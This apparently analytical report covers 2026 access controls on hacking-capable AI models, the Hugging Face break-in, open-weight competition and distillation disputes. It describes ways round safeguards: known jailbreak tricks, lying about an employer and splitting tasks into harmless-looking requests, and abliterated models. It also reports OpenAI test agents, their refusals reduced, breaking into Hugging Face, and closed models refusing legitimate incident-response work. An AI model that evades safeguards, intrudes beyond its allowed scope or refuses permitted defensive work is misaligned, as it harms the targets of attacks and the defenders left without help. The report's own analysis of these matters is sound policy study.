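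OpenAI uses a similar system. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that OpenAI gave unrestricted use of its hacking-capable models only to vetted security researchers and to government and corporate partners. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, it kept the full abilities for a small group of testers and planned to widen access, with less restrictive safeguards, through a programme called Daybreak. The main difference for an ordinary user is that the public version of Astra refuses advanced hacking requests, while Anthropic passes a flagged request to a weaker model.

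By November Anthropic had moved from inviting organisations to taking applications. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* says that security teams can apply through its Cyber Verification Program, and life scientists through a separate one. The security programme also covers Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5. With its safeguards off, Opus 5.5 scored 67.6% on one of Anthropic's hacking tests, against 76.3% for Mythos 5.2, so a team approved only for Opus still gets much of Mythos's hacking ability.

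### Evidence that the restrictions stop misuse

Anthropic tested Fable 5's classifiers before release. They kept the model from making any progress on a set of hacking tasks when nobody was trying to evade the classifiers. An outside tester sent the model harmful requests using 30 publicly known tricks for getting past safeguards, and it complied with none of the requests. Anthropic also offered rewards for a universal jailbreak, a method that defeats the safeguards on almost any request, but more than 1,000 hours of attempts didn't produce one.

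AISI, however, made progress towards a universal jailbreak in brief testing. Anthropic accepts that it probably can't prevent every such jailbreak, and aims to make them so slow and expensive that it notices them before anyone uses them on a large scale.

That plan depends on monitoring. Anthropic keeps all requests to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for 30 days, even from business customers, because an attacker can split a job into many requests that each look harmless. This is a drawback for a company scanning its own secret code. Anthropic has since announced a system that checks records stored by the customer, and it lets some approved security teams keep an existing exemption until that system is ready.

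Anthropic's best-known example of monitoring predates Mythos. In November 2025 it reported that hackers it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude against about thirty organisations. The hackers told Claude they worked for a security firm and split the work into small, innocent-looking tasks. Anthropic noticed the activity, banned the accounts and alerted the targets, but the hackers had already broken into a few of them. Anthropic has also banned users over possible biological-weapons work and detected large-scale attempts to distil its models.

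The espionage case shows why a developer might want to vet people before giving them a strong hacking model. The hackers got past the model's refusals by lying about their employer, which a vetting process can check. The case also shows how late monitoring can be in catching misuse.

Nearly all of this evidence comes from the company that runs the restrictions. Anthropic chooses which cases to publish, benefits commercially when its monitoring looks effective, and can't count the misuse it missed. Its accounts are more believable where they include failures, such as the successful break-ins and AISI's progress on a jailbreak. AISI is also the most independent of the testers. But a test of safeguards doesn't measure how many criminals gave up or switched to another model. To learn that, outsiders would need access to the monitoring records, including rejected applications and any abuse by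 approved users.

### How long the head start lasted

Defenders first received Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. If the four-to-seven-month lag that AISI measured on hacking also applied to this model, open models would match it between about 7 August and 7 November.

The calculation assumes that the old lag still holds, but an unusually large jump could take longer to match. Access also began later for most defenders. On the same assumption, the organisations that joined on 2 June had a head start of two to five months, and one approved in mid-November might have had none.

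Suppose Mythos Preview finds a flaw on 1 May. An outside firm takes a month to confirm it, the maintainers take two weeks to write a fix, and most users install it within another six weeks. Those users are protected by the end of July, just before the earliest date an open model might catch up. If confirmation instead takes four months, they are protected only in late October, near the end of the range of dates when an open model might catch up. If the flaw still has no fix in mid-November, the delay before open models catch up has given users no lasting protection from it.

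The six weeks it takes to install updates are also risky, because a published fix shows attackers where the flaw was. Axios reported that Mythos took 31 minutes to write an attack on an already disclosed flaw in the core of Windows. The count of 629 fixes overstates how many flaws no longer posed a risk by November, because it includes every fix that maintainers had released, whether or not people had installed it.

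Open models had not caught up by the early date. In July, UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 before Moonshot published its weights. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model did not gain full control of the target in any of 41 tasks based on known flaws in the Chrome browser, while the best American models did so in 20 on average. In the 32-step attack on a simulated network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, against 28.5 for the best American models, although it completed the whole attack once in ten attempts.

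The agencies concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, poorly defended business networks if someone directed it and gave it a way in. The simulation had no active defenders. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* also found that Kimi K3 was much more reliable than GLM-5.2 on long attacks but had no confirmed success on the hardest set of tasks. Moonshot then released the weights, as TechInformed reported.

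By October defenders were worse off, as GLM-5.3's attacks on Firefox showed. Barry estimates that GLM-5.3 was comparable to the closed models of about March, shortly before Mythos Preview. Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in November, came closer to the frontier in general ability, but general ability does not reliably predict hacking ability.

Open models had probably not matched everything Mythos Preview could do by early November, but they could already do some of the work that an attacker would want from it. The restriction seems to have lasted towards the long end of the range. That was long enough for Mozilla to fix hundreds of flaws in its browser, but too short for most open-source maintainers who received a report, since about seven in eight reported flaws still had no known fix.

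Anthropic could not have secured even this much time on its own. By August, four closed models that other people could use had completed the same simulated network. Their developers kept safeguards on the public versions, and the delay would have ended sooner if any developer had released a model without them.

### Who decides and who has to wait

One objection to Project Glasswing is that a private company decided whose software would get early protection. Shevlane anticipated this objection and accepted that developers might choose badly, answer to nobody and favour whatever helped them sell their services. He proposed that governments or independent bodies set the rules for access, which developers would then apply, as shops do with the legal age for buying alcohol.

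Anthropic consulted the US government about expanding Glasswing, but it published no external rule that bound its choices and described no right of appeal for organisations it left out. Government control can also harm defenders, since a US order in June cut off even approved users for at least two weeks. Shevlane also suggested a shared service that would host models from many developers and employ experts to decide who could use each one, so that a hospital, for example, could apply to a body with no product to sell it.

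He also questioned whether publishing a model would spread power more fairly. A person who downloads it can use it but has no say over how others use it. Some technologies mostly help people who are already powerful. When handcuffs became widely available, ordinary people did not gain the power to arrest anyone, because only the police had the legal authority to do so.

The analogy works less well for finding software flaws. A small company needs no special authority to scan its own code, and a thief would act without it. Both would gain from an open model of this kind. Shevlane's point about freedom and control still holds, however, because the company could not stop the thief from using the model.

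Smaller defenders waited longest for access. Anthropic estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations and researchers would probably need the most advanced security tools, but in June about 200 organisations had Mythos. The best reply is that many more people benefit from Mythos than have access to it. A clinic that runs Windows is safer when Microsoft fixes Windows. But Microsoft won't fix the clinic's custom software or notice that its patient database has been left open to the internet.

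The first partners were also largely American, and European banks without access worried about being attacked with tools they could not use to test their own systems. In response, Mistral, a French developer known for open-weight models, began building its own alternative. If Mistral publishes the weights, Anthropic's decision to exclude the banks will have helped bring about the open release that the restriction was meant to delay. Anthropic also refused a request from a member of a Chinese think tank. That refusal is easier to defend on security grounds, but it leaves Chinese hospitals and banks to find the flaws in their systems without Mythos.

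Limited access can also strengthen companies that are already large. Amazon, Google and Microsoft had Mythos Preview from the start, as did the security companies CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, whose smaller competitors did not. Anthropic's classifier for distillation makes it harder for others to copy dangerous abilities into a model without safeguards, but it also protects Anthropic from cheaper competition.

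Some of these advantages have shrunk. Mythos Preview cost $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, while Mythos 5.2 costs $8 and $40. The public can use Fable for most other work, and a small security firm can now apply for Mythos without waiting for an invitation, though Anthropic still decides whether to accept the firm.

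## The Hugging Face break-in and the defenders whom closed models refused

Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that when Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, Dianne Penn, who heads product management for Anthropic's research teams, accepted that the model's cautious safeguards would divert some legitimate security work. A month later, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face. Hugging Face's staff asked closed models to help investigate the break-in, but the models refused much of the work, so the staff finished it with GLM-5.2, Z.ai's open-weight model.

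### How Hugging Face investigated the attack

The attack lasted from 9 to 13 July. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reports that the intruder accessed some internal datasets and several credentials (passwords and keys) that the company's services use. The company found no sign of tampering with the models and datasets it hosts for the public. By then it knew that the attacker was an autonomous AI system, but it did not know whose system it was.

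Hugging Face already used language models to sort its security alerts, and it credits them with uncovering the break-in. But according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, which covers the company's fuller report of 27 July, the alerts did not get the priority they deserved, so nobody connected them during the attack.

Staff then had to find out what the agents had done and which credentials they had touched. A company that doesn't know which credentials an intruder has must replace them all or risk another break-in. The agents had taken about 17,600 actions, most of which failed, and the records were too long to review by hand.

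The investigators first sent the records to closed models through the developers' hosted services. The records included real attack commands and malicious code, and the safeguards blocked the requests. Hugging Face later identified the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*). Fable passes flagged requests to Opus, but Opus had its own safeguards.

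So Hugging Face's staff ran a compressed version of GLM-5.2, which needed less memory, on their own machines. With AI doing most of the reading, they rebuilt the timeline, decoded the attacker's code, listed the exposed credentials and separated real damage from decoys. Hugging Face says this took hours instead of days. The analysis also didn't send the stolen credentials in the records outside the company's systems.

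"Hours instead of days" is Hugging Face's own estimate, and because the company hosts open models, it has an interest in showing that they help defenders. But OpenAI (2026), which has the opposite interest, confirms that Hugging Face had already begun containing the damage and reconstructing the attack with open models when the two companies' teams made contact. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, dates OpenAI's discovery that it was behind the break-in to 20 July. OpenAI had asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so.

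The headline of CNA's *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent shows cost of US guardrails* slightly overstates GLM-5.2's role. Hugging Face describes using the model to analyse the attack, which is different from stopping it.

### Why the safeguards refused the defenders

Hugging Face complained that the safeguards "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker". A better classifier would only partly fix this, since someone who wants to reuse malicious code may ask the same questions about it as an investigator would. An attacker can also claim to be an investigator, much as the hackers who used Claude for espionage posed as a security firm.

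Developers had heard complaints about models refusing defenders before. In April, Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) reported that OpenAI had introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model with fewer restrictions for vetted users, after some of its security partners ran into refusals.

A wrongful refusal does more harm during an attack than in ordinary work, because the intruder may still have working credentials while the defender looks for another tool. It also sends an honest user to a model that no developer monitors. Lukasz Olejnik, a security researcher at King's College London, told CNA that restricting legitimate defenders while attackers can still get capable models puts the defenders at a disadvantage. Shrenik Kothari, an analyst at the investment bank Baird, thought developers should change who gets which capabilities rather than remove the safeguards. Hugging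 Face also said the episode was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models" and sent its feedback to the developers.

### What one incident can support

The case is good evidence that defenders should have a capable model that no outside party can switch off. Hugging Face drew the same lesson and advised others to choose and check such a model before they need it. If the model refuses, defenders can easily find versions with the refusals removed. CBS News counted more than 8,000 models on Hugging Face's site under the search term "abliterated", which describes models altered in this way.

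Running an open model is harder for a small organisation. In the comments on Hugging Face's disclosure, one reader asked whether a company without expensive servers could analyse such an attack. Another replied that four small desktop AI machines would be enough to run GLM-5.2, but gave no test results. A small company could rent computing power or use a hosting service, but it would then have to send the attack records outside its own systems and would again depend on another company.

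The incident is much weaker evidence about whether open release helps attackers. The agents ran on OpenAI's own models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger internal prototype, and OpenAI had reduced the models' refusals to measure how well they could hack. Hugging Face had at first wondered whether the intruder was using a hosted model with its safeguards defeated or an open model without any. Keeping the weights closed did not protect Hugging Face, because the failure happened inside the company that held them.

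After the break-in, OpenAI could deactivate the prototype, encrypt it and bar its own researchers from using it, because the weights were closed. There was also an identifiable company to answer for the damage.

### Whether trusted access would have been enough

OpenAI had a programme for this kind of work before the break-in. By June, according to Axios, it was giving vetted defenders a version of GPT-5.5 with fewer safeguards so that they could study malware and analyse attacks. It added Hugging Face only after the incident. If Hugging Face had joined earlier, it might well have had a closed model that would do the analysis.

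Anthropic's programme would have been a less certain remedy. *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet* describes the earlier rules, which let approved users get help with some tasks that serve both attack and defence. But the programme did not cover Fable, and Anthropic warned that approved users might still be blocked wrongly. Some activities, such as writing ransomware or stealing data in bulk, remained banned for everyone, and records of a real break-in could easily contain commands that look like them.

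Anthropic aimed to answer applications within two business days, so a company that applied on Monday 13 July, the day the attack ended, could have expected a decision by Wednesday. That is a long wait during a break-in, when GLM-5.2 could do the work in hours.

In *The Defender's Window*, OpenAI president Greg Brockman advises companies to get approval for AI-assisted investigation before they need it, and to practise on logs and alerts. Hugging Face gives much the same advice about timing. The SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* warns incident responders not to assume that their tools will work on material from a real attack. A team that tests its model only on harmless examples might not discover the refusals until it is responding to a real attack.

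Advance approval still leaves the developer in control of access. The developer can suspend an account by mistake, or a government can order it to cut off access, as the US government did in June for approved Mythos users. The defender may also have to send confidential records to a company involved in the incident. Had Hugging Face used OpenAI's programme, it would have been sending evidence about the attack to the attacker's owner, and neither company would have known for the first week.

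A well-prepared company would use a closed model for its greater ability and keep an open one in reserve. The reserve model doesn't need to be the best available. GLM-5.2 was well behind the frontier in hacking, yet it was good enough to analyse an attack by stronger models, probably because reading a record of a break-in is easier than carrying one out. The incident therefore supports keeping models like GLM-5.2 available, but it gives much weaker support for publishing a model as capable as Mythos.

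### What the closed developers changed

OpenAI added Hugging Face to its trusted-access programme and encouraged other defenders to apply. In September it invited about 300 security leaders to its headquarters to discuss how to get AI tools to defenders, including those who run public services, according to Axios' *OpenAI convening security leaders ahead of cyber announcement* (2026).

Anthropic made changes that bear more directly on what went wrong. In August, it promised in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) to reduce blocks for vetted users and extend the programme to Mythos. The new rules, set out in its *Cyber Verification Program*, took effect on 6 October. Their lowest tier, Defense Access, is open to individuals as well as organisations.

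| | Earlier programme | Defense Access, from 6 October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Opus and Sonnet | Recent versions of Mythos, Opus and Sonnet |
| Work allowed after approval | Some tasks useful for both attack and defence | Incident response, malware analysis, checking flaws and similar work |
| Target for a decision | Two business days | Two days |
| Does Anthropic keep records of use? | Yes | Yes, with some exemptions |
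| Can approved users still meet wrongful blocks? | Yes | Yes |

Anthropic was already planning wider trusted access in June, so the incident didn't start these changes, though it may have sped them up. Anthropic also kept the default safeguards, so a company that has not applied for trusted access can still run into refusals when it is attacked.

Companies that hire a security firm may also have to wait for help. A firm with Defense Access may use it only on its own systems and needs a separate approval to work for clients, which Anthropic aims to give in about a week. Anthropic can also narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that violates its policies. That power is reasonable for a gatekeeper, but it is also why Hugging Face's advice to have a model of one's own still makes sense.

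### Whether broad access favours defenders

Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, drew a broader conclusion than his company's disclosure did, writing that "all defenders (not just a few selected ones)" needed more powerful, unrestricted models, especially open ones. More than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, made a related argument in an open letter in July. In the passages CBS News quotes, they say that when attackers use advanced AI, "defenders need access to models with comparable capabilities", and that open models help people find and fix vulnerabilities.

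Trusted access could also provide comparable capabilities to those who pass vetting. OpenAI argues for this narrower approach in its cybersecurity plan, which calls for equipping "trusted defenders" faster than adversaries can adapt. The disagreement is partly about how many small organisations this vetting excludes.

Defenders benefit from closed models as well as open ones. Brockman asked the public version of GPT-5.6 Sol to check his personal website. It found 13 weaknesses in about 15 minutes and spent an hour fixing them. This is an anecdote from someone who sells the product, and he thought many of the weaknesses were probably harmless on their own. But it shows how quickly a defender can act when the person who finds a problem also owns the system and can install the fix. It also shows that a closed model's safeguards still allow plenty of ordinary defensive work.

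Repairs take much longer when other people have to make or install them, as the backlog of open-source flaws and the attacks on Firefox showed. More access to models would help both attackers and defenders find flaws faster, but it would do little for someone waiting for an update.

Attackers can also tolerate more failures. Most of the agents' actions against Hugging Face failed, but a few successes were enough. The company's technical report, as Forlini quotes it, concludes that AI agents let attackers try more routes and replace failed ones faster, while leaving defenders with more evidence to interpret. Brockman thinks AI could eventually favour defenders by writing more secure software and proving mathematically that programs are safe. He may be right, but the old software will still be in use for years.

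In hacking, broad access seems to help organisations that can repair their own systems quickly and to endanger those that can't. The number of flaws found does not show which effect is bigger.

Dario Amodei's reply to the letter, published by Anthropic, puts more weight on biology. He thought broad access was at least as likely to favour attackers as defenders. He argued that a sufficiently capable model might let someone quickly turn a virus into a pandemic weapon with widely available materials, while defending against it would take years even in the best case. His example was Operation Warp Speed, the US programme to accelerate the development and distribution of covid-19 vaccines.

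This is a forecast about future models, and Hugging Face's experience neither supports nor refutes it. But the two fields differ in how quickly defenders can respond. A software company can send the same fix to millions of computers overnight, while a vaccine has to go through trials, manufacture and distribution, and AI can shorten only some of that work. Someone could therefore consistently want open models for analysing cyberattacks and still oppose publishing one that can explain how to make a pandemic virus.

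The pre-release testing Amodei wants can show whether a model helps a novice with dangerous biology or writes a working attack on a browser. It can't by itself show whether attackers or defenders gain more, because that also depends on how quickly hospitals, software companies and ordinary users can respond. A regulator would also have to measure those response times.

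## Kimi K3, competition and the dispute over restricting open weights

On 16 July 2026, the day Hugging Face disclosed its break-in, the Beijing company Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3, at first only through its own service. Eleven days later it published the weights, so anyone could download a model that came close to the best American ones. By then US officials were considering sanctions on Chinese developers, and dozens of companies had signed a letter against restricting open weights.

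### A strong model that few people can run

K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, about 24 times as many as gpt-oss-120b. According to Moonshot AI's official description, *Kimi K3*, the model uses only 104 billion of them for each token. Most of the network consists of 896 "experts", of which K3 selects 16 at a time. This reduces computation but not memory, because any expert may be needed for the next token. The weights take up 1.56 terabytes, so just storing them would require twenty processors of a kind that can each hold all of gpt-oss-120b.

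Artificial Analysis (2026) tested K3 on the day after its launch and also measured what it cost to complete an average task.

| Model | Weights | Score on the Intelligence Index | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Closed | Higher than K3 | $1.04 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Closed | Similar to K3 | $1.80 |
| Kimi K3 | Open from 27 July | 57 | $0.94 |
| GLM-5.2 | Open | 51 | $0.32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Open | 44 | $0.04 |

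Claude Fable 5 also scored higher than K3. K3's hallucination rate, a measure of how readily a model makes up answers, was 51%, compared with 39% for its predecessor, K2.6.

Moonshot charged $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens for Kimi K3. Fortune's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (2026) gives Fable's output price as $50. The saving over OpenAI's Sol was much smaller. Tom's Hardware's *Moonshot AI releases weights for Kimi K3* puts Sol's input price at $5, so K3's was 40% lower, but an average task cost only about 10% less. The cost of a task also depends on output prices and on how many tokens the model uses.

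### Whether many hosts brought the price down

Supporters of open weights expect them to lower prices. Only the developer of a closed model and its partners can sell access to it, but any company with enough hardware can host an open one. Every host offers the same model, so customers can easily switch to a cheaper host. This should push the price towards the cost of running the model, and the developer can't charge much more than hosts that paid nothing towards training.

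Prices for the older K2.6 fit this account fairly well. Token Monopoly, a small price-comparison site, lists 22 hosts on its page *Best value Kimi K2.6 API providers*. A customer who sends 150 million tokens a month and receives 30 million would pay Moonshot $263. Eleven hosts charge less, with the cheapest at $204, and three charge more.

Willison (2026) noted in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* that, on the day Moonshot published the weights, seven companies were already selling Kimi K3 through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models. Most charged the same as Moonshot. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3 (Low) API Provider Benchmarking & Analysis* still found no host charging less than $3 and $15 after K3's successor came out.

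The licence probably explains much of the difference. Moonshot's 2025 licence for K2 only required large businesses to display the model's name. Under the K3 licence, a company that sells access to models and has annual revenue above $20 million, counting its affiliates, must reach a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially. Interconnected's *Kimi's tightrope* calls that threshold "comically low" because almost every cloud platform that resells models exceeds it.

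Moonshot wanted as much as 30% of the revenue from K3 services on Microsoft's, Amazon's and Google's clouds, according to a Reuters report cited in Channel Insider's *Moonshot AI Seeks 30% Kimi K3 Revenue Share From US Cloud Giants*. A host that needs $10 per million tokens to cover its own costs would have to charge at least $14.29 if it gave Moonshot 30% of its revenue. But Moonshot's contracts with hosts are private, so the licence may not be the only cause. K3 is also harder to run than K2.6, which may have kept out some of the small companies that undercut Moonshot on the older model.

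Companies that host Kimi K3 compete on quality. By November, Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3 (Max) API Provider Benchmarking & Analysis* covered eleven hosts, including Amazon. Their accuracy ranged from 95% to 101% of a reference copy's, and one accepted only about a fifth as much text at once as the others.

Moonshot finally lowered its price in October, when it replaced K3 with Kimi K3.1 Pro at $2 for input and $10 for output, a third less than K3, as The Geek's *Moonshot представила Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026) reported. By then Z.ai and DeepSeek had gained on K3 in performance rankings, and customers willing to accept a weaker model could already use much cheaper ones. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3* gives a median output price of $2.10 for large open models, a seventh of K3's. Competition between developers therefore seems to have lowered Moonshot's prices more than competition between hosts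 did.

It is harder to tell whether open models have forced closed developers to charge less. Anthropic cut its prices for Mythos by about two-thirds during 2026, but it was also competing with OpenAI, and its costs may have fallen.

### Who uses Chinese open models

Several American companies had adopted Moonshot's models before K3. Cursor, which makes a popular programming tool, used Kimi to help build its coding agent, Composer 2. DoorDash's chief technology officer said the food-delivery company gave "lower-level work" to K2.6. A business can switch partially in this way, sending routine tasks to a cheap model and keeping an expensive one for the rest.

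The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on China jointly reported on 20 November that Chinese open models were already in wide use across the American economy. During their seven-month investigation, the committees requested documents and briefings from Airbnb, DoorDash and Cursor's developer, Anysphere. They concluded that businesses chose the models for their price, near-frontier performance and ease of customisation, and that no American open model competed on the same terms. They also found that much of the use was hard to track.

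The National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* reports that Chinese models accounted for roughly 61% of the tokens OpenRouter processed in mid-2026. Their share of the whole market may differ, because OpenRouter attracts developers who want to compare models and switch between them, and its figures exclude companies that buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic or run models themselves.

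A share of tokens can also be very different from a share of spending. At the July prices Fortune lists, output tokens from Fable cost more than 57 times as much as those from DeepSeek V4.

Developers also build on Chinese models. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a US congressional commission on China, counts more than 100,000 models on Hugging Face derived from Alibaba's Qwen, though the count doesn't show how many of them people use.

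Open weights have given buyers cheaper alternatives and some freedom to change supplier, which supports part of the claim that they foster competition. There is less evidence that they have enabled more companies to build such models. Moonshot, Alibaba and Z.ai compete hard with one another, but few companies can afford to train a model like K3, and Alibaba is also an investor in Moonshot.

### Who gains from giving models away

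Serving K3 is expensive too. Most users are unlikely to run it themselves because of the hardware it requires, according to The Standard's *Moonshot AI releases full model weights of its Kimi K3*. They depend on a host, often a large cloud company.

Even Moonshot lacked the computing power to meet demand. Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* reported that the company stopped taking new subscriptions three days after unveiling K3. Publishing the weights let other companies serve the customers Moonshot had to turn away, and the licence entitled Moonshot to negotiate for a share of the proceeds. Investors valued the company at about $50 billion in October, up from just over $20 billion in May, so giving away the weights has not stopped it from attracting capital.

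Chipmakers and cloud companies benefit from open models for a different reason. When a product gets cheaper, people usually buy more of the things they use with it. Running a free model still requires processors, which Nvidia sells, and data centres, which Amazon, Google and Microsoft rent out.

The Chinese government has strategic reasons to support open release. Luong describes a loop in which wide adoption helps developers improve their models, which then attract more users. She also argues that openness has helped Chinese developers stay close to the frontier despite having less computing power. The House committees see support for open release as part of a plan to make other countries dependent on China. They cite a directive from China's State Council to build an open-source ecosystem with "international influence", and state researchers who recommended pairing cheap exports with products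 that are hard to stop using. The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) also warns that widespread use of Chinese systems gives the Communist Party leverage abroad.

That leverage is weaker over copies people have already downloaded. The Chinese government could still influence users who rely on new versions, or on licences that Moonshot might tighten again. Closed American models are easier to cut off. After the Commerce Department made Anthropic suspend foreign access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June, France's president, Emmanuel Macron, warned that the United States could "turn off the switch" overnight. Foreign businesses can reasonably want an open model as insurance against this, even if they don't trust its developer.

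Customers benefit from lower prices whatever the supplier's motives. But companies that support openness out of self-interest may stop when their interests change, as Meta did for a few months when it replaced Llama with a closed model.

### The letter of 24 July and Anthropic's reply

K3's launch turned this commercial rivalry into a political dispute. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*, the Trump administration considered measures against open models, including sanctions on Chinese developers accused of copying American models. Officials were also reportedly considering banning American companies from using Chinese open models.

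Another possibility was the Entity List, the Commerce Department's trade blacklist. American companies need a licence to send goods, software or technology to a listed company, and the department will probably refuse it. Officials from several agencies had approved adding DeepSeek in 2025, but the administration held back to avoid raising tensions with China, according to *US holds off blacklisting China's DeepSeek* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times.

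On 24 July, 25 companies and organisations published a letter, "Open Weights and American AI Leadership", urging the government not to restrict open-weight models. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, promoted it in his first post on X. Constantin (2026), in *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't*, pointed out that the three most prominent companies that had not signed, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, led the market in closed models and had the most to gain from restrictions. OpenAI and Google signed over the following weekend, and the number of signatories eventually passed 70.

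The signatories argued that open weights widen access to AI, strengthen competition and give customers more control. They also claimed that openness makes safeguards easier to develop and that broad access helps defenders, a claim that Hugging Face's experience only partly supports. They wanted governments to address unauthorised copying through targeted laws and contracts, without restricting open models in general.

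| Company | Position in July | Commercial interest |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Promoted the letter | Sells processors to companies that train or run models, open or closed |
| Microsoft | Signed at the start | Rents out computing; discussed hosting K3 with Moonshot |
| Mistral | Signed at the start | Publishes its own open-weight models |
| OpenAI | Signed after first abstaining | Sells closed models, but also published gpt-oss |
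| Anthropic | Did not sign, but opposed a ban | Sells closed models that compete with cheaper Chinese ones |

Although OpenAI signed the letter, its head of strategic futures, Dean W. Ball, wrote that same month that a world dominated by open models could lead to "full AI communism", which he called "a dystopian hellscape".

Dario Amodei answered the letter on 27 July in a statement published by Anthropic. He wrote that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models and called those without dangerous capabilities "a public good". His greatest fear was that an authoritarian government would build more powerful AI than the United States and use it for military dominance or repression. He argued that this danger did not depend on whether the government published the weights, and that the most dangerous model might be one that China trained in secret and gave only to its army and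 security services.

His second fear was misuse, and he accepted that open models might carry more risk of it. But he argued that banning American businesses from using them wouldn't help, because "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses". He wanted the US to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China, stop large-scale distillation, and require safety tests for all sufficiently capable models.

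David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, was among those who accused Anthropic of using safety concerns to protect its business. Amodei acknowledged that a ban would shield American AI companies from competition, but denied that this was his aim. His opposition to a ban is more credible because it goes against Anthropic's immediate commercial interest. But two of his alternatives would hold back the Chinese developers that undercut Anthropic's prices, and restrictions on chips would also reduce Nvidia's sales. Since each side's proposals suit its business, their arguments have to be judged on the evidence.

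### Copying a model through its answers

Distillation lets a developer copy abilities from a closed model without stealing its weights. The developer sends the model many questions or tasks, saves its answers and any reasoning it can extract, and then trains its own model to produce similar responses. MeriTalk's *Congress opens inquiry into Chinese AI and data security concerns* describes the method as querying a model tens of thousands of times to mimic it.

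A gatekeeper can keep a model's weights private, but others can still train a new model on the answers it sells to customers. The new model has none of the original's vetting, monitoring or classifiers, and if its developer publishes the weights, nobody can add these safeguards later.

Distillation is an ordinary technique when the owner of the original model allows it. Thinking Machines, an American company, used Kimi K2.5 to generate some early training data for its model Inkling. Chinese developers are accused of copying closed models without permission. The House committees say that major Chinese companies used fraudulent accounts and proxy networks, which hide where requests come from.

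Early in 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese developers of extracting abilities from Claude, and OpenAI warned lawmakers that DeepSeek was targeting its models. In April the White House alleged "industrial-scale" extraction campaigns. VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) reports that in September Anthropic named Moonshot and Zhipu (also known as Z.ai) among the developers whose attempts it had disrupted. OpenAI said it had stopped an effort to extract its models' hidden reasoning, and linked part of the activity to people associated with Moonshot.

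Moonshot told Chinese media that K3's gains came from changes to its architecture, not from distillation. Its official description credits the new design and methods with making K3 about 2.5 times as efficient to scale up as K2. That could be true even if Moonshot also trained on Claude's answers, since a better design and better training data can each improve a model.

Outsiders can't settle how much distillation contributed, because the accusers hold the account records and Moonshot holds the training data. The accusers also have a commercial interest in the dispute. The House committees conclude that much of China's apparent progress rests on abilities taken from American models. Amodei thinks distillation can bring Chinese models to within a few months of the frontier, using less computing than training from scratch would require, but can't take them past it.

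Withholding a particular ability from ordinary customers may still make it harder to copy. K3 was much further behind in hacking than in general work. When UK AISI and CAISI tested how well it could turn known flaws into attacks, it scored 32%, above GLM-5.2's 24% but well below the best American models. The Decoder suggested that distillation might explain the gap. If a closed model refuses to write attacks, a developer copying its answers gets few examples of them.

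If that explanation is right, the protection was short-lived. The House committees say that an American developer, which they don't name in their foreword, reported in September that Zhipu's newest open model could build complete attacks at about the level of Mythos Preview. Barry's estimate puts the model, GLM-5.3, slightly lower. By either estimate, an open model gained a good deal of hacking ability within a few months of K3's release. The gain could have come from ordinary training as well as distillation.

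Closed developers have tried to make copying harder. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (Zhou, 2026) describes a system Anthropic introduced in October that stops users from altering the record of a conversation to draw out the model's reasoning. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that such defences would soon affect some Chinese developers' smaller updates, which depend on post-training, the stage that refines how a model does particular tasks. He expected limits on computing power to matter more for the large training runs behind flagship models.

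### Whether a ban on American firms would stop attackers

A ban on use by American businesses would mostly affect companies that obey the law. Criminals could still download the weights, and the ban would not apply to those in other countries. In late September and early October, an attacker broke into several large South Korean banks and other financial institutions. Citing public reports, the House committees say the attacker used a hacking tool developed in China that ran on a DeepSeek model. Stopping all American companies from using DeepSeek would not have affected that attack.

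A ban that also covered hosting and distribution would have a little more effect. Few criminals have the hardware to run K3, so most who want to use it have to go through a hosting company. American hosts would have to turn them away, and Hugging Face would have to remove the model's files. But attackers could choose a smaller model or use hosts abroad. Some would leave American hosts, which can monitor and suspend them, for foreign ones that may not.

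Much of the harm from such a ban would fall on American defenders. Hugging Face could not have used GLM-5.2 to investigate its break-in after the closed models refused. A business might need special permission to test its systems with the tools attackers use.

Placing a developer on the Entity List wouldn't ban its models either. The listing restricts what Americans send to the developer, so it doesn't cover downloading a model. Zhipu was already on the list when Hugging Face used GLM-5.2. A listing can still create legal risks for an American company that sends technical information back to the developer, which may discourage lawful use.

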